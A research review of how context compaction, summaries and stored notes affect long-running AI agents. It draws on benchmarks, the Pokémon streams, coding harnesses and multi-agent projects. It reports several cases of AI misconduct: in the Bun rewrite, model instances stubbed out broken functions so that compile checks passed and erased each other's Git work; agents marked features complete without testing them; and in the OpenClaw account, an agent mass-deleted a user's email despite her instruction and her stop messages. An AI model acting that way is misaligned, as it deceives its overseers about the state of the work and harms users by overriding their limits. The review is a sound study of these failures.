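In one coding task, an agent had worked out why a mathematics library gave a wrong result and had found an existing function that would help fix it, but hadn't yet edited anything. Four summaries left out the function, and all four continuations failed. Finding the function again took about half of the eight remaining actions. Eight summaries named the function, and four of these led to a fix in time.

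A summary can also keep a fact but omit the decision that the agent based on it. In another search, the agent had rejected a medical article because it had eight authors instead of seven. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three also recorded that the agent had moved on, and one only listed the mismatch. All four led the agent to the right answer. The other eight presented the article as still worth checking, and five of them led the agent to use up all 39 of its remaining actions.

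Summarising sometimes saves work because it makes a model reread the whole history. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol summarised a search of 145 rounds and picked out two results that the agent had seen but never followed up. The agent then confirmed the answer in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run.

### The same moment with and without a summary

A dataset analysed by Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) provides stronger evidence that compaction causes repeated work. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* examines 590 points at which a harness compacted the history of an agent using simulated apps, such as a payment service. The dataset's creators restored the situation at each point and let the agent continue several times, sometimes with the original context and sometimes with the new summary, a comparison missing from CompAct-Bench.

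At 344 of the 590 points, the agent made more wasted calls in its next three actions when it had the summary than when it had the full history. A wasted call is one that fails or repeats an earlier call. The average increase was 0.35 calls. In one example, the agent was reading a list of payment requests. With the full history, it wasted no calls in five attempts. With the summary, in four of five attempts it tried to use variables that the summary described but that no longer existed, got an error and downloaded the list again. In the fifth, it reread a description of the payment service that it had already fetched.

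The authors chose this example for its clarity, and its effect is about five times the average. With three to five attempts per condition, some of the 344 increases must be due to chance. The agent had a context window of 4,096 tokens, far smaller than those of current agents. The results show that a summary can cause repeated work, but not how much it causes in ordinary use or how often the task then fails.

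Pakhomov and Nijkamp also looked for warning signs in the agent's behaviour before each compaction and found only weak ones. Their best simple rule would have blocked 16% of all compactions and prevented 21% of the harmful ones. Blocking the same number at random would have prevented 16% of the harmful ones.

### Memory, vision and reasoning in the Pokémon loops

The Pokémon streams contain far longer loops, but nobody has replayed them with a better summary. Any judgment about whether memory or something else caused them therefore relies on what viewers saw in the model's reasoning and notes.

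Mt. Moon is a cave with a few levels near the start of the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours to get through it in one run and wandered around the area for 69 hours in the next. It kept taking the same wrong route, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten and searched for exits along solid walls.

Lost memory explains some of Claude's repeated work. After losing a battle sent it back to a point before the cave, Claude wrongly concluded that it had already got through and deleted its notes on the route. It also had trouble recognising what was on the screen, which accounts for much of the time it spent at walls. Other mistakes happened while the information was still available, so a better summary wouldn't have prevented them. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom seemed to recall more than its last few messages and rarely appeared to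 read its notes.

In the second of these runs, Claude got out of the longer-running confusion after Critic Claude, the copy of the model that reviewed its notes, pointed out that it was in a loop. The comment didn't change Claude's vision, so poor vision can't have been the only thing keeping it stuck. Opus 4.5 later got through the cave with little trouble, but its vision and its use of notes were both better, so its success doesn't show which improvement mattered more.

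Silph Co. is a multi-floor office building where the player must find a key card on the ground. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps there, compared with about 29,000 in the whole game before it. It repeatedly checked the same floors, and its notes were not a reliable record of so many rooms.

Memory was probably the smaller part of the problem. Opus 4.5 often failed to notice items on the ground, even though the harness labelled them, and it assumed such items were worthless. When it did see the key card, it often mistook the card for an unimportant character. A complete record of searched rooms might have made things worse, because it would have listed the card's room as already searched. The model finally picked up the card on a repeat visit. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* credits the model's progress to this kind of persistence and describes its vision as still a serious weakness.

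The clearest case of lost memory is a deleted note. In Victory Road, Opus 4.6 worked out what a floor switch looked like and wrote it down. One viewer recalls that the note helped it with later switch puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. The agent itself removed accurate information from its external notes, so the harness's summaries did not cause the loss.

Even so, the missing note doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.6 dismissed switch tiles that it had noticed. It also tended to push boulders around before looking for a place to put them, and when it did think of looking first, it was easily distracted. These were failures of reasoning, and the note would have made up for some of them by telling the agent what to look for. To measure how much time the agent lost because of the deletion, someone would have to replay the puzzles from the same saved game with the note restored.

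## Files and version history as memory in long coding work

Coding agents save much of their progress by doing the work, because the code they write stays on disk. In CompAct-Bench, an agent that had lost its whole history but kept its partly finished code still solved most of its coding tasks. Programmers usually keep code in a folder called a repository, where a program such as Git stores past versions of the files. When an agent makes a commit, Git saves a snapshot of the files with a short message from the agent. An instance that starts with an empty context can read the latest messages, see which lines changed between any two commits, and go back to an earlier version if the current one is broken.

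Tests and compilers add to this record. Running a project's tests shows which features work now, though tests can miss problems nobody thought to test for. The compiler lists the lines it can't build. Both check the current code, so running them again gives an up-to-date answer, while a note written yesterday may be out of date.

A repository records the code much more fully than the thinking behind it. A commit shows that the agent replaced one library with another, but it shows why only if the agent explained the change in the commit message or a comment. Rejected approaches are often not recorded. An agent that tries a fix and sees it fail usually undoes it before committing, so the next instance may try the same fix. Unfinished work can also be hard to recognize. A function that always returns zero might be correct, or it might be a placeholder that the agent meant to replace later.

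### Anthropic's harness for coding across sessions

Anthropic's November 2025 engineering post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a way to fill these gaps. The company's engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop across many contexts with only a short request, such as building a clone of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The harness could compact the history, but the agent still didn't produce a web app good enough for real use.

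One reason was that the agent tried to build the whole app at once. Its context often ran out in the middle of a feature, and the next instance found half-written code with no explanation. That instance had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summaries didn't always contain clear instructions.

A different failure appeared later in a project, when several features already worked. A new instance would look through the code, see progress and declare the job done. Features that nobody had started didn't appear in the repository. A better summary might not have helped, because the user had asked for a clone in one sentence and nobody had written down what it should include. The failure therefore seems to be as much a missing specification as a loss of memory.

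Agents also often marked features as complete without checking that they worked end to end, according to a summary of the post by ericfode. For example, a button's code can look correct even though clicking the button does nothing. In a long run, the next instance sees the feature marked complete and moves on.

The engineers' remedy was to use one session to prepare the project and all later sessions to build it. It has five parts:

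1. The first session gets its own prompt, which asks the model to set up the project. The model writes a start-up script and the files that later instances will need.
2. The model expands the user's request into a feature list. For the claude.ai clone, this contained over 200 features, each with a description, steps for testing it and a field that records whether it passes. The entry for the "new chat" button has five steps, from opening the main page to checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. Every feature starts out marked as failing.
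3. A progress file, called claude-progress.txt, holds a log of what each instance has done. An instance can use it to record things that the code doesn't show.
4. Git commits record the changes. The first shows which files the setup session added. Each later session has to leave the code free of major bugs, tidy and documented, so that the next instance can start on a new feature without cleaning up first.
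5. Each coding session works on one feature at a time and marks it as passing once it works. To test features as a user would, Claude had tools for controlling a web browser, as ZenML's *LLMOps database* notes.

The feature list deals with two of the failures. It gives each instance a piece of work small enough to finish within one context, and it shows later instances what is still missing. According to an AI Engineer page about a 2026 conference talk, the engineers stored the list as JSON, a strict format for structured data, because their models were less likely to overwrite a list in that format.

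A demonstration of the harness on PyPI, a public library of Python software, starts every session with a fresh context and carries progress forward through the feature list and Git commits. According to its instructions, a coding session can take 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, an app with 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of the basic method in an evening with a short script and a JSON file.

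Anthropic introduced the parts together, so the improvement it saw doesn't show how much each one contributed. The feature list also depends on each instance updating it accurately, because if one marks an untested feature as passing, every later instance starts from a false record. In a later harness, Anthropic used three agents, one to plan, one to write the code and one to evaluate it, so the agent that wrote the code no longer made the final judgment about it.

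Newer models may need less of this structure. Harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. For example, Anthropic dropped context resets for Opus 4.5.

### Compacting more or less often

If files preserve most of an agent's progress, compacting its history more often should do little harm. Jeanne Salle, Hardik Bhatnagar and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026). They ran four models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. After each compaction, the agent continued from its standing instructions and a summary it had written. The harness didn't keep the user's original request word for word.

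The agents worked on tasks from three benchmarks:

- In PaperBench, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and writes the code needed to reproduce its results. The researchers used three papers and allowed ten hours for each. Another model graded the code against a detailed list of criteria.
- In ProgramBench, the agent gets a working program without its source code and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The researchers used two file-management tools and allowed six hours for each. The score is the share of tests that the new program passes.
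- In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours and one powerful graphics chip to improve a small language model through further training. The researchers used two small models and three target skills.

The number of compactions per run depended on the model as well as the threshold, because some models fill their context much faster than others.

| Model | Context window | Compactions at 160,000 | At 260,000 | At 380,000 |
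|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.05 million | 15.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 27.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 million | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed little across thresholds. Opus 4.6 averaged less than one compaction per run at the highest threshold, so comparing its scores there with those at lower thresholds is close to comparing runs with and without compaction. Gemini compacted too rarely for its scores to show much about compaction's effect.

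GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest of the four, was more sensitive to the threshold. On PaperBench it scored about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, which matched the other models, but only 0.38 at 160,000. On ProgramBench, where almost everything the agent needs is in its files, its score hardly changed. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much from run to run to show whether the threshold mattered.

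The number of compactions alone can't explain the drop. GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline at about eight. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and reorient themselves more easily after compaction. Alternatively, developers may have trained the million-token models more on continuing from a summary. The experiment's results are consistent with either explanation.

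It's also unclear whether the compactions caused the trouble or resulted from it. The GPT-5.3-Codex runs with the most compactions spent most of their time rerunning the same tests and rereading the same files. Lost information may have caused these loops, but a run that loops for any other reason also fills its context and triggers more compactions. The comparison between thresholds is stronger evidence because the researchers set the thresholds.

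### Five ways to compact the same history

Salle and colleagues also compared five strategies at the 160,000-token threshold. For each one, the table shows either the reported PaperBench score or whether the score stayed close to that of an ordinary summary.

| Strategy | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarises its own history | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
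| The harness also clears old tool results | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| The harness also saves the full history to disk | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | 0.24 |
| The harness removes older reasoning before the summary | Close to baseline | 0.43 | Close to baseline |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, writes the summary | Close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

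No strategy clearly beat the ordinary summary on any of the three benchmarks. Some did worse, but only with certain models, so a developer who tests a strategy on one model can't assume it will work as well with another. Haiku's summaries worked for Opus 4.6 but not for the two OpenAI models, perhaps because Anthropic makes both Haiku and Opus.

The result for the saved history is surprising because the harness wrote every message and tool result to a file before compacting, and the summary gave the file's location. But the file was at least as long as the history that had just triggered compaction, so reading all of it would have triggered compaction again. The scores don't show whether the agents searched the file for particular facts instead. Anthropic's feature list avoids this problem because it is short and contains what the next instance needs to decide what to do.

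These comparisons are based on few runs. Each PaperBench score averages six runs, two on each of three papers, so the drop from 0.38 to 0.24 could easily be chance. The scores also exclude runs that ended without a valid submission, which were common on the other two benchmarks, so an agent that lost track too badly to submit anything usable didn't lower its model's average. However, failure rates varied by model, and no strategy had consistently more failures than the others.

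### Why CompAct-Bench found larger losses

CompAct-Bench, in which agents succeeded only 56.7% of the time after compaction, seems to contradict these results. Much of the difference comes from how much time the agents had. CompAct-Bench's tight limit on actions left agents little room to recover lost information, while those in the October study had hours. On PaperBench, the harness prompted a model that stopped early to continue, with a message that it had plenty of time left. An agent could reread its files or redo an hour's work and still get full marks for the result.

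In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, Jithin VG and Ditto PS (2026) show that a time limit can cancel the benefit of compaction. They had a model with 27 billion parameters repair real software in a context window of about 49,000 tokens, with compaction either on or off. Without compaction, a session failed when it ran out of room. When sessions had no time limit, compaction raised the success rate in long sessions from 41% to 53%. When sessions were limited to 60 turns or 45 minutes, the agent succeeded in 27 of 67 long sessions with compaction and 32 of 67 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing a summary typically took more than two and a half minutes of the time the agent needed for the repair.

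The improvement without a time limit also shows that compaction can help an agent as well as harm it. Most failures in that experiment happened when the model's reasoning in a single turn used up the rest of the context window, and a shorter history left more room for that reasoning.

The length of the summaries probably mattered too, but comparing them by retention ratio is misleading. CompAct-Bench's 10% target left roughly 230 to 550 tokens to summarize an average coding history, depending on the cut. In the October study, the models chose the length themselves. Ten percent of a 160,000-token history would be 16,000 tokens, and models often write much less than that. The models in the October study may have kept a smaller share of the history but still had more room for details such as function names and test results.

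The studies also differ in what the agent could recover from its environment. In all three of the October study's benchmarks, the agent's work stays in files. CompAct-Bench includes web searches, which leave nothing on disk, and after a late cut the agent did far worse on the searches than on coding tasks. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on tasks where most of the progress is in files. Scoring explains some of the remaining gap, since PaperBench and ProgramBench give credit for partly finished work.

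### Porting Bun to Rust

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler catches many memory errors that had caused crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the rewrite took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Up to 64 instances of the model worked at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how they shared information.

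Before any instance wrote code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig into Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a guide called PORTING.md. Other instances then worked out from the code how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to specify, and saved their conclusions in a table for later instances. These files recorded decisions that the old code didn't state. Each instance could follow them without having seen the discussion, and reviewers could check new code against them.

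Files also held the list of remaining work. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The harness saved them to a file, grouped them by part of the program and divided them among the instances. Later it did the same with crashes and failed tests. Each instance's task was the next error on the list, so it didn't have to keep track of what the project still needed. Once the full tests were running on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

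At least two other instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and were told to look for faults. In one case, a reviewer noticed that code which compiled without errors would free the same memory twice. A fresh context was useful here because the reviewer hadn't read an argument for why the code was right.

About two minutes after the main translation began, instances working in the same folder started running Git commands that set aside or erased one another's uncommitted changes. Sumner stopped this by banning every Git command except those that commit a specific file. Later, Claude treated an instruction to get the code to compile as permission to replace functions that had errors with empty ones. The compiler accepted these, so the error list got shorter even though the functions hadn't been fixed. Sumner fixed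 this by telling reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation.

One bug came from a temporary value that was never replaced, even though a comment said it should be. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and an instance had temporarily set the size of each block in that list to 64, with a comment saying that a later phase should insert the proper number. The code compiled and passed the tests with the temporary value still there, but the maximum number of names had dropped from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. This was one of 19 known bugs that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. The comment recorded what remained to be done, but unlike the compiler errors, it wasn't on any list that the harness gave to later instances.

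A rewrite like this suits agents with limited memory unusually well. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and Bun's tests, which contain about a million checks, didn't depend on the language the program was written in. An agent designing something new would have neither, and would need to record more of its decisions.

### A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language for such proofs. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents had to translate a known proof into Lean, filling in every step that mathematicians leave out.

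The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Code from these attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding routine lines. The project succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, moved it to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University.

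The Prove2Me platform keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others. Agents used this map to choose what to prove next, and Anthropic says it was particularly helpful for "mitigating memory degradation". DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, describes the map as the platform's central idea.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that ordinary shared files work badly for such a project because agents editing the same files interfere with one another, and a change to one theorem can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. Prove2Me therefore stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof and doesn't let anyone change the statement after publication. This lets an agent rely on a theorem that another agent is still trying to prove.

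This design records several things that a code repository usually omits. An agent can split a hard theorem into smaller ones and show that the hard theorem follows from them. The platform then lists the unproved smaller theorems as open problems, so other agents can see what remains to be done. An agent can also submit a proof that a statement is false, which saves others from trying to prove it. Each proof must include a plain-language explanation of its main idea. However, an agent that tries a method and gets stuck has no proof or disproof to submit, so another agent may try the same method.

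An agent can't mark a theorem as proved unless the proof passes Lean's check. But Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so on Prove2Me, people review the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the most important steps before agents begin. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program also confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's standard library of mathematics.

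It isn't clear how much of the success came from better memory. Prove2Me also made checking faster and existing results easier to find, and Anthropic didn't test these features separately. A smaller project shows at least that agents can coordinate through such a record alone. Agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions and communicating only through Prove2Me took three days to write a Lean proof of Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

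A stronger model later produced the Fermat proof again without the specialised platform. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents, all using an early version of that model, did this with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the proof took 30 hours with the new model. The model and the number of agents had both changed, so the two runs don't show how much Prove2Me helped, but the agents in the faster run still kept a shared record outside their own contexts.

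## False notes that later instances believe

Lean checks every proof on Prove2Me, but most summaries and notes go unchecked. An agent can introduce a distortion, either by writing down something false or by recording a guess as a fact, and the next instance may have only the note to rely on.

A false entry in a summary does different damage from an omission. If the summary leaves out which rooms an agent has searched, the agent may search them again, which wastes time but can still lead it to the right room. If the summary wrongly lists a room as searched, the agent has a reason to skip that room, even if it is the right one.

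### A false record compared with a missing one

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two errors on 150 coding tasks, each tied to one stored record. A record might tell the agent whether it may overwrite a project's shared history. The study gave GPT-5.6-Sol the correct record, a false one or none, and kept everything else the same.

| Stored record | Tasks handled correctly and safely | Runs with an unsafe action |
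|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| False | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Missing | 45.3% | 9.3% |

The agent did only slightly better with no record than with a false one, so a missing record doesn't reliably lead to a successful search. But the agent took unsafe actions more than four times as often with a false record as with none.

Similar errors seem to occur in ordinary use. In a sample of 100 real coding sessions, Peng and colleagues found 40 likely cases in which an agent kept relying on old information after new evidence contradicted it. A model picked out the candidates, so the count is approximate.

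### How a guess becomes a fact

A false note can survive many compactions because the agent keeps restating it. The agent writes down a guess but leaves out the words that marked it as uncertain. The next instance treats the guess as fact and acts on it, so its history fills with work based on the claim. When that history is compacted, the claim goes into the new summary.

One CompAct-Bench search shows how this process starts. The question was about a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s by merging a girls' school and a boys' school. Early on, the agent typed "gold rush town" into a search, although the question didn't mention gold. The agent kept using the phrase in later searches, and all twelve compactors then treated it as part of the task. Several continuations settled on a school in a gold-rush town, even though that school had been formed from three schools instead of two.

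*KEEPER* (2026) trains models to write better memories. It uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims that survive when a model rewrites its memory. It tracks each false claim separately, because a claim can disappear from the memory without being corrected, or return after a correction.

Deleting a false note may not get rid of it permanently. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes agents that store records of past tasks and general rules drawn from those records. A false rule influences what the agent does, and the agent stores a record of those actions. If someone deletes the rule, the agent may later derive it again from those records.

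The paper's evidence for this cycle is a statistical association between older and newer rules. The paper also compares agents that stored only raw records with agents that also stored rules. Adding the rules lowered success on all three benchmarks with two of the models, but raised it on two of the three with the other model. Storing conclusions can therefore lower success, though the rules may have done so partly by displacing more useful records.

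### Four errors in the Pokémon runs

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, he wants Tea, an item that doesn't exist in Blue. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the agent confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to give it to the guard.

The error came from the model's training, so Gemini could have made it again even with all its notes erased. It's less clear how much the agent's memory helped to preserve it. Google uses the term "context poisoning" for severe cases in which misinformation about the game gets into several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and takes a long time to remove. In one such case, Gemini planned to walk in and out of a house in the hope that a guard would move. But Google doesn't show which goals or summaries mentioned the Tea.

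Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in Cerulean City during its first full run on the stream, where it had to talk to a character called Bill to make progress. One viewer reported that by the end, its knowledge base consisted almost entirely of false statements about how far it had got and how to continue. It kept searching the city's southern wall for a way forward.

Misread images or bad inferences could have produced these entries, but public accounts don't identify the source. Every prompt contained the knowledge base, so each new instance started with the same false statements. These may not have been the only problem, since another viewer thought Claude wouldn't try anything new when its usual actions failed.

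In the next run, Claude wrongly concluded after losing a battle that it had already got through the Mt. Moon cave. This mistake was easier to make because the game uses the name Route 4 for the land on both sides of the cave. Claude then recorded the cave as cleared.

From then on, Claude thought it had gone backwards whenever it found itself in the cave. To get out, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, because the game then returns the player to the last Pokémon Center visited. It saved this plan in a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and carried it out at least eight times in a row, sometimes after getting close to the real exit. Each time, it woke up at the Pokémon Center in front of the cave. Its notes wrongly placed that Pokémon Center on the far side, so every attempt looked like a success.

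Google reports that Gemini sometimes fainted on purpose too, and links this to context poisoning.

The Cinnabar Mansion, which delayed Claude Opus 4.5 for 112,000 steps, has switches that open some barriers and close others. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out how the switches and barriers were connected, and it kept writing down the wrong effects for the switches. The errors came mainly from bad inference, though poor vision may have contributed.

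Notes are risky in this puzzle because an accurate note that a barrier is open becomes false the next time the model presses a switch. The same model had used its notes well in the wildlife park it visited earlier, where the things it recorded stayed in place, so its trouble in the mansion doesn't seem to come from a general inability to take notes.

### Premature conclusions in CompAct-Bench

Chen and colleagues looked for two kinds of distortion in the summaries that preceded failed runs. A factual distortion is a statement that contradicts the history. A premature commitment presents an open hypothesis as settled without new evidence.

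Premature commitment appeared in 56.7% of failures in which the agent still had actions left and 46.0% of those in which it ran out. Factual distortion appeared in 40.3% and 35.2%, respectively. When a summary contained a premature commitment, the agent was 5.2 percentage points more likely to act on an unproven hypothesis and 7.0 points less likely to repeat a search without a new reason. This fits the idea that a false entry can lead an agent to stop searching.

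These associations among failed runs don't show that the distortions caused the failures. A question with a tempting wrong answer might lead the compactor to write an overconfident summary and the agent to answer too soon. Early failures were also rare, so the comparison is based on a small group.

The figures probably understate how much false information the summaries contained. Chen and colleagues didn't count a false claim as a distortion if the original agent already believed it and the compactor copied it accurately, even though the claim would mislead a later instance.

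The school search shows how an overconfident summary can make an agent stop too early. Just before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Australia, formed from a girls' and a boys' school in 1991. But "Emmanuel" is a Hebrew name, not a Latin one, and the original agent kept looking until it found the right school. One compactor's summary listed Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that continued from it submitted that wrong answer after two actions.

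Recording the doubt had limited benefit. Agents that read about the Hebrew name searched for longer, but most then settled on a different wrong school. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and both left other candidates open. One of those successes hardly counts, because the agent found a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

Agents can also jump to conclusions from an accurate summary. In another search, the agent had to identify one of three physical therapists who had written a study together. The twelve summaries accurately described the work so far, but with eleven of them the agent gave a wrong answer early, mostly after 29 to 70 of its 140 available actions. It found three authors who seemed to fit and never properly tested whether they were the right ones.

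### Errors that researchers planted

Some researchers have deliberately put errors into agents' memories, which gives better evidence about cause and effect. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that answer questions about long conversations containing text and images. In their example, a record mislabels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user later asks for photos of frangipani, the assistant finds this record and cites it as evidence for the wrong picture.

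Jiang and colleagues planted omissions, distortions and other errors in the records for questions the assistant had previously answered correctly. For each error, they also ran a control that reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any facts. The assistant gave 267 wrong answers after the errors were planted. Restoring only the missing or altered fact corrected 209 of them, so the planted errors themselves caused most of the wrong answers. Another 55 were due to chance or also occurred in the control, and three stayed wrong.

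Whether an agent notices a false note seems to depend on what else it can see. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, altered the notes of an agent that answers research questions by searching the web. The agent could clear its own context and continue from a list of tasks and a list of "verified facts". The researchers changed entries at three points:

- Right after the agent wrote its plan, it followed the altered plan to the end without objecting. It hadn't gathered any evidence that could contradict the plan.
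- Several steps after the agent recorded a fact, it often noticed the change, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context.
- After a context reset, it never recovered from a changed fact.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that an error is undetectable in principle once a reset has removed the evidence. That goes too far for a web agent, which could look up the same page. But the agent had little reason to search again, since its notes presented the fact as verified and didn't record its source. The study was also small and informal, and it reports examples instead of success rates.

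More recent models can spot some kinds of false information but not others. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 read ten simulated days of conversations and update its memory each night. Before each update, Zou corrupted some of the messages, using passages and words from *Moby-Dick* in some runs and mainly plausible but wrong details in others.

The model was good at recognising the *Moby-Dick* text. When this text corrupted 40% of messages, the model recalled as much as it did with clean conversations, and its memory in the run Zou inspected contained 112 notes marking content as corrupted. Plausible errors were much harder to spot. When 40% of messages contained them, the model's share of correct answers fell from 76% to 60%, and the memory Zou inspected contained only one note marking content as corrupted.

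Having a correct copy of the information didn't reliably help. For some questions, the answer appeared in several messages, at least one of which was left intact. The model answered 40% of these questions correctly when the other copies contained plausible errors, compared with 75% under clean conditions. The test used one model and three sets of conversations, but it suggests that a stronger model won't necessarily reject a false statement that looks ordinary.

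An agent may follow a false memory even after identifying the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" in a maths problem with doubling. The agent identified 61 as the right answer, but doubled it anyway and answered 122. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

### What ended the loops

Separate copies of the model, used as critics, had mixed success at correcting the agents. Critic Claude at first strengthened the Route 4 error by confirming that Claude had cleared Mt. Moon, but its later warning about the loop helped Claude get out. Guidance Gemini, its counterpart in the Gemini runs, sometimes caused new fixations.

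A likely reason is that these critics read much the same notes as the agent they were correcting. Guidance Gemini saw the same context as the main agent, so it had no independent way to tell which statements were false. Such a critic can still notice that the agent keeps repeating itself.

**Prompts.** Zhang instructed Gemini to play the second Blue run as a newcomer. According to Google, this worked at least partly, but it may also have kept Gemini from using accurate knowledge at a few critical points. The newer model used in that run may account for some of the success. Such an instruction can't correct a mistake that the agent made during the game and wrote in its notes.

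Peng and colleagues tried a more general prompt that told a coding agent to inspect its workspace and update any relevant information. The agent did so in 105 of 150 runs, but handled only 42.0% of tasks correctly and still took unsafe actions in 15.3% of runs. It chose what to inspect, and often didn't correct the record that mattered.

Opus 4.5 eventually found the key in the Cinnabar Mansion, apparently by chance, since viewers saw no sign that it had understood the switches. An agent can get past an obstacle by wandering, without correcting its notes, but this can take a very long time.

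The stream's operator polled viewers on whether to restart Claude's first run, and then restarted it. This removed the false knowledge base, but also every accurate note and all progress in the game. It didn't prevent new errors, such as the Route 4 mistake, which Claude made in the next run.

**Checking and repairing the record.** Peng and colleagues' system, StateWise, worked much better in their tests. Before the agent acts, StateWise changes or removes stored records one at a time to see which ones affect the planned action. It checks those records against the actual files and settings, or asks the developer about anything only a person can decide. It then corrects the stored record and has the agent plan again.

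In the comparison that included the refresh prompt, StateWise handled 88.7% of tasks correctly, with no unsafe actions. The corrections also lasted when the researchers cleared the conversation and workspace between tasks and kept only the memory. Agents with a repaired record completed 92.7% of later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0% for agents that kept the false record.

These tests suited the method, since each task had a single planted error and the system could look up the truth or get it from a simulated developer. Jiang and colleagues' repair method also needs a source to check against, because it goes back to the original conversation to rewrite a record that was wrong from the start. Zhu and colleagues propose storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact, so that an agent can find the source again after a reset.

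## User rules that disappear from summaries

If a summary omits a user's rule, the agent may do something the user has forbidden without any sign that it has made a mistake. For example, an agent that forgets "don't touch the billing code" can edit that code and still pass the tests. Omitting a finding usually only delays the agent, because evidence such as a failing test can lead it back to the function it was repairing.

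A later instance can find traces of a goal, such as half-written code or a feature list, but a prohibition that the agent has obeyed leaves no trace. If a user tells the agent not to change the billing code and it complies, the code looks just as it would if the user had never mentioned it. The rule may exist only in the conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* suggests that models write summaries to continue the task, and that they need the rules only to continue it correctly.

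*What Compaction Destroys* points out that harnesses compress safety rules and logs of past events alike, though only the rules need their exact wording. A summary can shorten "Suggest deletions but wait for my approval" to "clean up the inbox", which sounds like the same job but omits the approval requirement. Constraint erosion is the loss of such rules over successive summaries.

### An inbox deleted after compaction

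In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw, running on a computer in her home, work on her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, for weeks according to Fortune (2026). Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process. It then started deleting emails in bulk. She sent several messages telling it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer.

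Only Yue's account links the deletions to compaction, and nobody has published the compaction summary. She says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed one. The loss of the rule also can't explain why the agent ignored the messages she sent after the compaction. Public accounts don't show whether those messages reached the model while it was working. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent afterwards edited its MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction.

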